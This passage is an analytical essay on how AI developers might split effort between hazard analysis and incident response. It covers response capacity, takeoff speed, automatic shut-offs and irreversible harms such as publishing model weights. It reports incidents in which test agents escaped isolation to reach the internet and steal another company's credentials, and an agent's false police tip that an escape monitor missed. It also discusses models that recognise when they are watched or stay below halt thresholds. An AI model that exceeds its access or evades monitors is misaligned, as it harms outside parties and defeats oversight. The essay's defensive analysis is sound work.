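The formula also counts only the average harm. With few surprises and repairable harm, the best split leaves a serious incident costing $35.5 million. Putting everything into response would cut that to $24 million but raise the average over good and bad years from $6.3 million to $9.6 million. A small company that would go bankrupt from a $35 million loss might reasonably accept the higher average to make a serious incident less costly. Ehrlich and Becker make the same point about people who dislike risk.

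### Capacity that serves a hazard nobody listed

Some response capacity is useful against dangers that its builders never considered. A recent example comes from cryptography. Secure internet connections rely on mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve. Large quantum computers, which nobody has built yet, could solve some of these problems, so NIST published "post-quantum" standards that rely on different ones, and organisations began slowly switching to the new standards.

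On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, but they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different principles. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

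People prepared the new standards for quantum computers, but they turned out to be a remedy for discoveries made with AI. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies described the new threat as coming "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing". Without a tested replacement, defenders would have had to start designing one in December. An earlier version of a model, kept for a rollback, is similarly useful whatever has gone wrong with the current one.

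The example is limited because a replacement protects only the systems that have adopted it, and most of the work is still to come. According to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), an executive order had already brought the US government's deadline for finishing the move forward from 2035 to 2030, and Google's deadline is 2029.

AI has also found weaknesses in the newer mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in July, researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. This affected no system in everyday use. In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on the kind of problem that ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's standards, rely on, and said it was now "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long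 run.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) examined the November result and found that the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones that were already far out of reach. CIRG still expects the attack to improve, and its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) recommends that organisations continue the move, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and design systems so that staff can quickly replace any one scheme.

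The last of these is the most general form of response capacity. The standards withstood the December findings partly by luck, since nobody had chosen them with AI in mind. An organisation that knows where it uses each scheme and can replace it will cope with the next discovery too, even if that discovery breaks the new standards. Otto reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) advisory urging a faster move stressed that being able to replace a scheme matters as much as the scheme's strength.

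For an AI developer, a model from a different training run is a better backup than last month's version of the current model, which may share its faults. Customers who can switch to another company's model are protected against faults, hacks and government orders.

The formula leaves all of this out, because *D* covers only the harm from one kind of incident. Budgeting hazard by hazard will undervalue a spare model or a night shift in the same way, since each hazard seems to justify only part of the cost. But general capacity often starts as a precaution against something specific. The cryptography case is also a success for foresight, because cryptographers built the replacement for one particular danger that they had identified years before it could materialise.

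### Response capacity may encourage risk-taking

O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies with good ways to correct a released model would be less careful before release. Some reduction in care would be sensible. If response halves the harm from an incident, a given piece of analysis prevents half as much harm, so a developer should put somewhat less effort into analysis, which the formula already accounts for.

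A developer may take on more risk because it feels protected. Suppose better response halves the harm from each incident, and the developer then runs twice as many agents. Total expected harm is unchanged, but the irreversible part doubles because response doesn't reduce it. The developer benefits from the extra agents, while outsiders may bear much of the extra irreversible harm.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether safety measures make people less careful. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment in cars by driving less carefully, which cancelled out the lives saved. In a 2003 study of seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no support for this effect. Drivers also share the danger they create, whereas a developer's agents can harm people who had no part in its decisions.

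OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests on 7 July is consistent with the worry. The quick repair of the download service may have made restarting look safer than it was, although pressure to finish the tests could explain the decision equally well.

Ehrlich and Becker's work on ordinary insurance offers a partial remedy. They showed that insurance need not make people careless if the premium falls when they take precautions. A developer could apply the same idea by requiring further analysis each time it uses its response capacity. For instance, the engineer who stops a run could refuse to restart it until somebody has written down what went wrong and how the new set-up differs.

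### How companies divide their effort now

Companies publish safety frameworks but not safety budgets, so the best public evidence on how they currently divide effort between hazard analysis and incident response is what they promise to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by staff of the organisation SaferAI, scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion is scored from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent.

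Overall scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The table groups some of the criteria that bear on analysis and response. Its shares of total marks are calculated from the study's weights, and its medians from the study's company scores.

| Commitment | Share of total marks | Median score | Best score |
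|---|---|---|---|
| Cover known risks and justify leaving any out | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| Search for unknown risks before release | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Work out how risks would lead to harm | 10% | 14% | 41% |
| Halt development if safeguards fall short | 3.3% | 25% | 50% |
| Check that safeguards still work | 5% | 12% | 43% |
| Look for new risks after release | 1.3% | 8% | 63% |
| Define who to alert and what to do in an incident | 1.6% | 25% | 75% |

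Incident procedures are one of 65 criteria and carry less than 2 per cent of the marks. NVIDIA has the best score on this criterion, and a perfect score would add only 0.4 points to its total. The overall scores are therefore almost no evidence of whether companies neglect incident response, but they do suggest that the established practice behind the criteria gives it little weight.

The median company scores higher on incident procedures than on any of the three kinds of analysis at the top of the table, so the individual scores don't show a simple preference for analysis. Nine of the 12 companies score zero on searching for unknown risks, the work that would lower *u* as far as possible. In their frameworks, companies mostly promise to watch for two to four well-known dangers, and they include little about unexpected dangers or emergencies.

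The best scores are more useful for deciding what to do next. A company can improve its incident procedures by copying NVIDIA's, but it has no good example to follow in searching for unknown risks, where the best score is 10 per cent. SaferAI's researchers similarly suggest that the gaps in governance are wide because good practice exists but few companies have adopted it, while methods for analysing risk may still need inventing. Early improvements in incident response may therefore take less effort than early improvements in open-ended analysis.

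The researchers scored whether a company's documents contain a commitment, not how good it is, and a company may do more or less in private than it promises. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest totals, and agents of both companies caused incidents in July. That doesn't prove the frameworks are useless, because both companies run some of the most capable agents and published accounts of what went wrong.

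The scores are also out of date. They cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026 with one that dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and they do not reflect the changes OpenAI made after July. A developer could show how it divides its effort by publishing the hours its staff spend on each kind of work, without revealing anything an attacker could use.

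### Is response undersupplied?

Mengesha makes the strongest published argument for moving effort towards response. Existing work on AI governance concentrates on testing, limits on use, audits and regulation, all of which come before a failure. Monitoring and incident reporting have begun to attract attention, but proposals for managing a crisis across several organisations are rare. Prevention won't stop every failure, since even a safeguard that works 99% of the time fails about ten times in a thousand runs.

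Mengesha still puts prevention first for risks to human survival, and the formula shows how that is compatible with too little effort going into response. Suppose there are few surprises, the harm is repairable, and a company has put five units of effort into analysis and one into response. Analysis has cut the probability of an incident by 69 per cent, while response has cut the harm by 31 per cent. Yet one more unit of analysis would reduce expected harm by 8 per cent, and one more unit of response would reduce it by 28 per cent.

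Mengesha argues that the shortage exists because response capacity is partly a public good, meaning that customers, rivals and the public benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. The costs fall on the companies that slow down, release less, or pay for staff and servers that stand idle until an incident occurs, so each company would prefer that others bear them.

Suppose a system for warning outside companies would cost a developer $1 million a year, save outsiders $3 million and save the developer $200,000. Society would gain from the system, but the developer would lose money, so it wouldn't build it. A switch that stops the developer's own agents might cost the same but save the developer $2 million in damage to its own servers, so it would build the switch without any encouragement.

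The argument therefore applies best to the shared parts of response, such as warnings, common procedures and plans compatible with a cloud provider's. It is much weaker for a developer's own monitors and rollback. OpenAI, for example, had strong reasons to be able to reverse its GPT-4o update, and it did so within days.

Prevention is often a public good too. The open path in OpenAI's network made testing easier for its own staff, while most of the early harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in it. In the climate change experiments that Mengesha cites, players pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much is needed, their contributions collapse, even among players who would prefer to cooperate. Because those players are paying for prevention, the experiments support the view that companies spend too little on safety as a whole, but don't show that they underfund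 response in particular.

Some of Mengesha's other reasons apply mainly to response. A company that publishes the conditions under which it will act loses room to bargain with regulators and rivals. Warning systems need constant upkeep, and without it they shrink into occasional reviews that give no early warning. False alarms erode trust and create pressure to relax the rules. Unlike a finished safety test, which can be filed as evidence, a night shift that had nothing to do for a year looks wasteful.

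Mengesha measures none of this. Whether the next unit of effort should go to response depends on how much of each companies already do, and the framework scores suggest that many have done little of either. If so, the easy steps in analysis may still be worth as much as the easy steps in response. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

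A developer that has left a hacking agent a known path to the internet should close that path before hiring a larger response team. A developer that has already closed it is closer to the example company with five units of analysis and one of response, and Mengesha's advice fits it well.

The public-good argument also affects who should pay. Developers can fund their own monitors and switches because they benefit from them directly. Warnings and joint plans need outside intervention, such as a legal duty to warn affected companies or public money for the registry that Mengesha proposes. Governments could also require the safeguards that mainly protect outsiders, including isolation during hacking tests, since a developer that considers only its own losses will tend to underinvest in them too.

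## How the speed of AI progress shifts the balance

The right split between hazard analysis and incident response may change from one year's models to the next, because new models bring new hazards and can do harm faster. How long people have to adjust depends on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

### Fast, moderate and slow takeoffs

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs, which last decades or centuries, from moderate ones lasting months or years and fast ones lasting minutes, hours or days. During a slow takeoff, people would have time to try out responses and build new institutions. During a fast one, he wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", so people would have to rely on preparations already in place.

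Bostrom expressed the speed as a fraction:

Rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

The speed of AI progress depends on how much effort goes into making systems more intelligent and how hard they are to improve. It could increase sharply once AI systems do the research, because each improvement would add to the effort behind the next. *Superintelligence 6*, an online commentary on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, described his case for faster takeoffs as weak. It argued that spare hardware and training material could make progress easier only once, and that developers had probably used up both already. The case therefore depended on a huge increase in research effort.

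In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that needs only economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be very fast, since doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, whereas world output now grows by about 3 per cent a year and takes over 20 years to double. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. Other researchers think the economy would grow normally until a powerful system suddenly took over, so they expect no warning in the statistics.

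The word "slow" has misled people about AI takeoff. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a LessWrong essay, proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because smooth progress can bring powerful AI sooner. In the researcher Tom Davidson's economic model, for example, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes far better than people within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

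### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Bostrom's optimisation power is now partly measurable, because AI already does some of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and tentatively attribute about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

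The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

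- Ability grows with both computing power and better software. If computing power grows no faster than before, software must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Better software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must rise four- to ninefold.
- Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the new pace takes more help each month. The figure today may be about ten.

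Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits this result. But the result depends heavily on the second step. If labour counted for two thirds and experiments for one third, a 2.5-fold improvement in software would need four times the labour instead of six. Self-reports are also weak evidence, since experienced programmers in a 2025 METR trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) gives a firmer, lower figure. In July it inferred from an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merges each day that the company's researchers get more than twice as much done.

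Many experts expected a smaller speed-up. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, but too fast for most legislatures to respond to. A doubling measured once, at one company, is weak evidence for this extrapolation, but it gives a developer enough reason to plan for that outcome.

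### Delay costs more when harm grows faster

Takeoff speed describes months or years of progress, while an incident may last hours. The two are connected because more capable agents finish an attack sooner, and cheaper ones can attack in larger numbers. If the harm from an incident doubles every *T* days, a delay of *d* days multiplies it by

*M* = 2^(*d*/*T*)

In July, OpenAI's alert came 11 days after its agents regained internet access. If harm doubles every 30 days, an 11-day delay multiplies the damage by about 1.3. If it doubles every week, the delay multiplies the damage by about 3, and if it doubles every day, by 2,048.

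A response to a spreading attack must arrive before the attack has reached everything it can, or it prevents no damage. Suppose a malicious agent starts on one machine in a network of 1,024. It takes ten doublings to reach them all, so responders have ten days if the number of machines it controls doubles daily, and ten minutes if it doubles every minute. The table shows how many machines the agent controls when each kind of response stops it.

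| Response | Doubles every day | Doubles every hour | Doubles every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A committee meets after three days | 8 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| An engineer acts after one hour | 1 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Software acts after ten seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An engineer on duty has the greatest advantage over a committee when harm grows at a moderate speed, as in the middle column. When harm grows slowly, the committee does nearly as well, and when it grows very fast, neither helps.

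Recent tests suggest that attacks are moving towards the right of the table. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and let OpenAI's models attack it. A typical run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, typically took 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, and its quickest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). An attack started at six on a Friday evening would typically finish before half past nine on Saturday morning, two days before a weekday-only team returned.

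Real attacks would probably take longer. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody defended the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. An agent that has to avoid detection must also work more slowly, so a good monitor gives responders more time even when it detects nothing.

### Automatic shut-offs and false alarms

When harm happens too fast for people to respond, a developer can write the stopping rule in advance and have software apply it. Stock exchanges have done this for decades. American exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index of large companies falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. If it falls 20 per cent, they close for the day. They used the 15-minute pause four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

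Much shorter pauses can work too. On 6 May 2010, automated selling drove American share prices down steeply within minutes. Software at a Chicago futures exchange then paused trading in one heavily sold contract for five seconds, less time than an official would have needed to decide on a halt. According to the American market regulators' report on the crash, prices in that contract steadied and began to recover when trading resumed.

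These halts share three features that an AI developer could copy. The trigger is a number that nobody has to interpret, the first pause is short, and people decide what happens after a severe halt. For a group of agents, the number might be how many outside machines they contact, how many copies are running or how much data leaves the network. The developer could use any of these as a trigger without knowing why the agents are misbehaving.

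Automatic halts also go wrong. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times, and the halts made some funds harder to price. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and abandoned it within days, after traders hurried to sell before trading stopped. An AI agent that knew what triggered a halt might similarly do as much as it could before the halt, or stay just below the threshold. The developer should therefore hide the exact thresholds from its agents and use several signals together to trigger halts.

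The cost of false alarms determines when software should act without waiting for a person. Suppose a monitor raises an alert when an agent may already have done $10,000 of damage. Software can stop the agent at once, or the developer can wait an hour for an engineer to check. Stopping a harmless agent wastes $20,000 of work, and waiting lets a harmful one continue. If *p* is the chance that the alert is real, stopping at once is better when

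*p* × extra damage during the hour > (1 − *p*) × $20,000

| Damage doubles every | Extra damage during the hour | Stop at once if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Day | $290 | 99% |
| Hour | $10,000 | 67% |
| 10 minutes | $630,000 | 3% |

The faster the damage grows, the more false alarms a developer should accept. The developer can also make each false alarm cheaper. If the software saves the agent's work so the agent can resume after the check, a false alarm might cost $200 instead of $20,000, and the figure in the middle row falls from 67 to 2 per cent.

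When harm happens fast, money moves away from people who react to incidents and towards people who prepare for them. An automatic shut-off counts as response capacity, but hazard analysis includes choosing the signal that triggers it, the threshold, and the services that must keep running.

### Hazard analysis goes out of date

Fast progress also weakens the analysis. AISI's tests show how quickly a reasonable judgement about what models cannot do can become wrong.

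| When | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones: small and weakly defended, about 20 hours' work for a human expert | Claude Mythos Preview becomes the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Later in 2026 | The Last Ones, and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished | A newer version of Mythos Preview finishes them in 6 and 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy: stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra finishes all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11 that it completed |

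AISI partly anticipated this. Its April report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, warned that networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it the first time AISI tested them, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so a developer that had tested only that model would have concluded that the network still held.

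AISI has also tried to measure the pace by estimating how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded even that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

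These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a developer would need to repeat its analysis to keep it current. If it does so each time the length doubles, it needs 1.5 analyses a year at the slower pace and 2.6 at the faster one. If the pace doubled again, it would need about five. The STPA project at Google took five months, which is longer than the doubling time at the faster pace, so a team that took as long would finish with a report on the previous generation of models.

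The developer may not notice that its hazard analysis is out of date. AISI has only six hacking tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI cannot tell how much further the model's abilities extend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in measuring how well models do AI research. Publication adds a delay. Anthropic's August risk report covered events up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

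Developers can rely on isolation for longer than on a model's limited abilities. Where they rely on limited abilities, they should record in advance which test result would overturn their safety conclusion, and run that test on new versions of a model as well as on new models. Ten attempts are too few to prove that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones, but it also finished a network that the older version never finished.

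A safeguard on one company's model also loses value as other models catch up. AISI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, trailed the leading closed models on hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models from the first nine months of 2025. If the gap holds, anyone could download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability by about the middle of 2027. OpenAI could not switch that model off, so hospitals, banks and network operators have until roughly then to improve their defences.

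Faster AI progress pushes the balance in both directions. Harm grows faster, which favours work done in advance, but analysis also goes out of date faster, which favours the ability to respond to surprises. In the allocation formula, very fast progress would raise both the unforeseen share and the irreversible share, and extra spending on either hazard analysis or incident response helps least when both shares are high.

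Slowing down becomes more valuable as AI progress speeds up. A 2026 statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, warns that AI development may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, and says that society "may need the option to buy time". Its signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The statement also says that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The ability to pause is therefore a form of response capacity that several companies have to prepare together.

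### Learning from small failures

Slower progress gives developers more chances to learn from failures before the next jump in ability. This is the main safety argument for gradual deployment, in which a company releases a series of slightly better models instead of waiting to release one much better model. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of jailbreaks. When users find one today, the developer can fix it in the next version. In a fast takeoff, the developer might have to fix every weakness before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a repair was ready.

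The benefit depends on how many incidents happen before AI ability doubles. Suppose a developer has one minor incident a month, and one in ten of them reveals a certain weakness. If ability doubles every eight months, the developer has a 57 per cent chance of seeing the weakness before the next doubling. The chance falls to 39 per cent if ability doubles every 4.7 months, and to 22 per cent if it doubles every 2.35 months. Running more agents would produce more incidents and raise the chance again, but the extra incidents would also do more harm.

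Critics reply that early failures may not resemble the later ones that matter most. A weak model that misbehaves usually does so clumsily, so staff notice and correct it. A stronger model might recognise when staff are watching, and fixing a hundred clumsy failures would teach a developer little about that problem. The successful repairs could also make the developer overconfident.

The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. Anthropic had a classifier for escape attempts, but the false police tip went unnoticed for two months. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, reached the internet through the same download service in May and in July, so the early failure closely resembled the later one.

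Lessons about organisations probably transfer to more capable models better than lessons about current models do. A small incident can show that alerts go to the wrong team or that nobody knows who is allowed to stop a run, and these faults would matter just as much with a far more capable agent. Gradual deployment therefore improves incident response more than it helps complete the list of hazards.

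### When to do the work

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) considers five reasons why the value of safety work depends on when it is done. Nearsightedness favours waiting, because people can't see distant problems clearly and may work on the wrong ones. The other four mostly favour an early start. Course setting is easier before a field has settled on a direction. Self-improvement and growth, meaning better skills and more people, bring benefits in all the years that follow. Serial depth matters because some work must be done in sequence, so adding people at the end cannot make up for lost years.

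Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on setting the course, building skills and recruiting more people, and leave more of the direct work for later. That decade ended in 2024. Anyone who now expects a takeoff within a few years has far less time to benefit from training, so direct work deserves a larger share of their effort than it did when Ord wrote.

Cotton-Barratt, one of the three researchers who proposed the layers of defence, reached a related conclusion in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015). Nobody knows when a given risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the problem later. The paper therefore gives extra weight to the possibility that dangerous AI comes soon, even if that is unlikely, because only people working now can prepare for it.

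Both arguments apply to response capacity, which takes time to build. Suppose a serious emergency is certain to come within five years and equally likely in each, and a response team takes two years to recruit, train and test. If the developer starts today, the team has a 60 per cent chance of being ready in time. If the developer waits a year, the chance falls to 40 per cent. If fast progress puts half the probability in the first year and spreads the rest evenly over the other four, the chance is 37.5 per cent even if the developer starts today. In that case, a measure that takes a month, such as closing an unneeded connection or testing a stop command, has about a 96 per cent chance of being ready in time.

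A developer that expects fast progress should therefore begin with whatever it can finish in weeks, whether that is hazard analysis or incident response. Slower projects are still worth starting, because an emergency may come later than expected.

Laws take even longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, more than five years later. The original proposal had no specific rules for such models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. This lack of foresight was a real problem, but if the EU had waited until it could foresee what rules it needed, it would have had no powers in 2026. A law can allow for poor foresight by fixing who may act and how courts review their decisions, while leaving technical thresholds to rules that officials can revise within months.

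The same division works inside a company. A developer should hire and train analysts early, because their skills last, but analyze each model in detail shortly before testing it, because that analysis goes out of date. It should also set up a duty rota, contracts with cloud providers and the authority to stop a run years before it expects to need them. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, so people should plan a portfolio of work instead of betting on one date.

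AI may shorten some of these lead times. If it made analysts ten times as fast, as Cotra estimates for Anthropic's researchers, a five-month hazard analysis would take about two weeks, and keeping it current would become practical again. People would still have to check any model's analysis of itself. Recruiting a night shift, rehearsing with a cloud provider and passing a law depend on people who work at the usual speed, so developers and governments have the strongest reason to start those early.

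## How irreversible harm shifts the balance

An emergency that comes before the response team is ready does the most damage when nobody can repair the harm. Harms differ in how much a response can undo and in how long people have before the rest becomes permanent, but the formula for dividing effort treated the irreversible share as a fixed number.

### What a response can undo

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Some effects fade once people stop causing them, while others last unless somebody works to reverse them.

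| Harm | What a response can undo | What remains | When it becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad product update | The developer restores the earlier version | Decisions that users made on bad advice | Gradually, while the update runs |
| Stolen credentials | Staff replace them, and the stolen ones stop working | Whatever the thief did in the meantime | When the thief uses them |
| Stolen data | Staff close the hole | The thief's copy | When the thief copies it |
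| Published model weights | Websites delete their copies | Copies on private machines | Soon after publication |
| Published weapons knowledge | Almost nothing | The knowledge | When somebody dangerous reads it |
| Deaths | Responders prevent further deaths | The deaths so far | At each death |
| Permanent loss of control | Nothing, by definition | The whole loss | When the AI systems no longer need anything that people can switch off |

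Hugging Face replaced the credentials that OpenAI's agents had stolen, which made the stolen ones useless. A hospital can't make stolen medical records useless by replacing them, so it has a stronger reason to prevent the theft.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case in AI of a step that nobody can take back. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model, pass it on and train it further, which can remove its safeguards. The developer cannot filter or shut down those copies. Weights shared with a limited group can also become public. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later.

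Publishing weights also has benefits that an online service can't match. Hugging Face's investigators could analyse the July attack because they had an open-weight model to run on their own machines. Some of the harm may fade as defenders fix the flaws that a published hacking model can find. A model that helps people make pathogens stays dangerous for longer, because vaccines take time to develop and reach people.

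Knowledge is at least as hard to withdraw. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and soon published the work. The virus doesn't affect people, but scientists suspect that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. The researchers hadn't expected the result, so a hazard analysis before the experiment might well have missed it. But they still had time to think before publishing, which was the only step they couldn't reverse.

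### Why trial and error fails for existential risks

Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and "terminal", meaning it destroys the group or cripples it permanently. An existential risk is global and terminal, because it threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

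People learned to manage fires, epidemics and dangerous animals by suffering repeated harm and changing what they did. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so nobody could use the experience to do better next time. Bostrom therefore calls it unworkable to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience. People need the foresight to spot new kinds of threat and the will to pay for prevention before anyone has proof. He adds that institutions shaped by ordinary disasters may not suit this task, and that markets will probably undersupply protection that benefits the whole world.

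Wildavsky made an exception for dangers that people could not recover from, so he and Bostrom disagree mainly about how many dangers qualify.

Bostrom's argument is correct about the final catastrophe, but it doesn't rule out learning from smaller failures that lead towards it or responding while the catastrophe is still developing. An AI system that ends up beyond anyone's control may first go through hours or weeks when people can still stop it.

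The argument also requires a lot of foresight. Bostrom's own list of ways the world could end includes "something unforeseen", for which nobody can carry out a hazard analysis. He includes it because he thinks it would be foolish to assume that people have already imagined every serious danger.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have studied irreversible steps more generally, including those that would not be catastrophic. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that keeping such a choice open has a value of its own. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

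In an example adapted from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, planners can clear a forest for farming or keep it. If they keep it, it will be worth either 320 or 60, with equal chances, depending on what scientists find in it. Clearing it now is worth 200, and clearing it after the scientists report is worth 140.

A planner who has to decide today will clear the forest, because clearing it is worth 200 on average and keeping it is worth 190. A planner who can wait will keep the forest if it proves valuable (320) and clear it if not (140), for an average of (320 + 140) / 2 = 230, so waiting is best.

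Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version of the general result. If *K* is the value of keeping the forest, *L* the value of clearing it later and E an average over what might happen, then

Option value = E[max(*K*, *L*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*L*])

In the example this is 230 − 190 = 40. It can never be negative, because someone who chooses after learning more can always make the choice they would have made before. Fisher stresses that the option has value only because waiting brings information.

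### Whether to publish a model's weights

Suppose a developer has finished a model that has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious hazard, such as the ability to help an amateur make a pathogen. The developer can publish the weights at once. It can keep the model on its own servers and offer revocable access. Or it can analyse the model first and publish the weights only if it finds no serious hazard. This example uses invented numbers and counts everyone's gains and harms in the same unit.

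| Choice | Gain | Harm if the hazard is real | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 | 200 | 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −10 |
| Offer revocable access | 8 | 20 | 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 6 |
| Analyse, then publish if nothing turns up | 7 | 200 if the analysis missed it | 6.3 − 19.3(1 − *q*) |

Let *q* be the chance that the analysis catches the hazard if there is one. In nine cases out of ten there is no hazard, so the developer publishes and gains 7, which adds 6.3 to the expected value. If there is a hazard and the analysis catches it, the developer doesn't publish and the result is zero. If the analysis misses it, the result is 7 − 200 = −193, with probability 0.1 × (1 − *q*).

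Analysis gives −3.4 if it catches the hazard half the time and 4.4 if it catches it nine times in ten. Publishing after analysis beats revocable access only if *q* is above about 0.98. The two teams who analysed the internal test found an estimated 50 of 60 hazards, or 83 per cent, and that estimate excluded any hazard neither team could imagine.

Permanent harm makes analysis far more valuable. Perfect, free and instant analysis would raise the result of publishing from −10 to 9, but would raise the result of revocable access only from 6 to 7.2. Permanent harm also makes imperfect analysis less adequate, because each missed hazard does so much damage. In this example the developer does better by choosing a form of release that makes mistakes less harmful.

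Revocable access also lets the developer publish the weights later. Suppose the gains arrive evenly over two years and the developer offers revocable access for the first. If the hazard is real, it appears during that year and does 20 of harm, and the developer keeps the model on its servers. If no hazard appears, the developer publishes the weights for the second year. The expected result is 6.9, which is 0.9 more than two years of revocable access would give. But the developer should publish only if it is at least 95 per cent sure that a year of use would have exposed the hazard. At 90 per cent, the expected result of the plan falls to 5.1.

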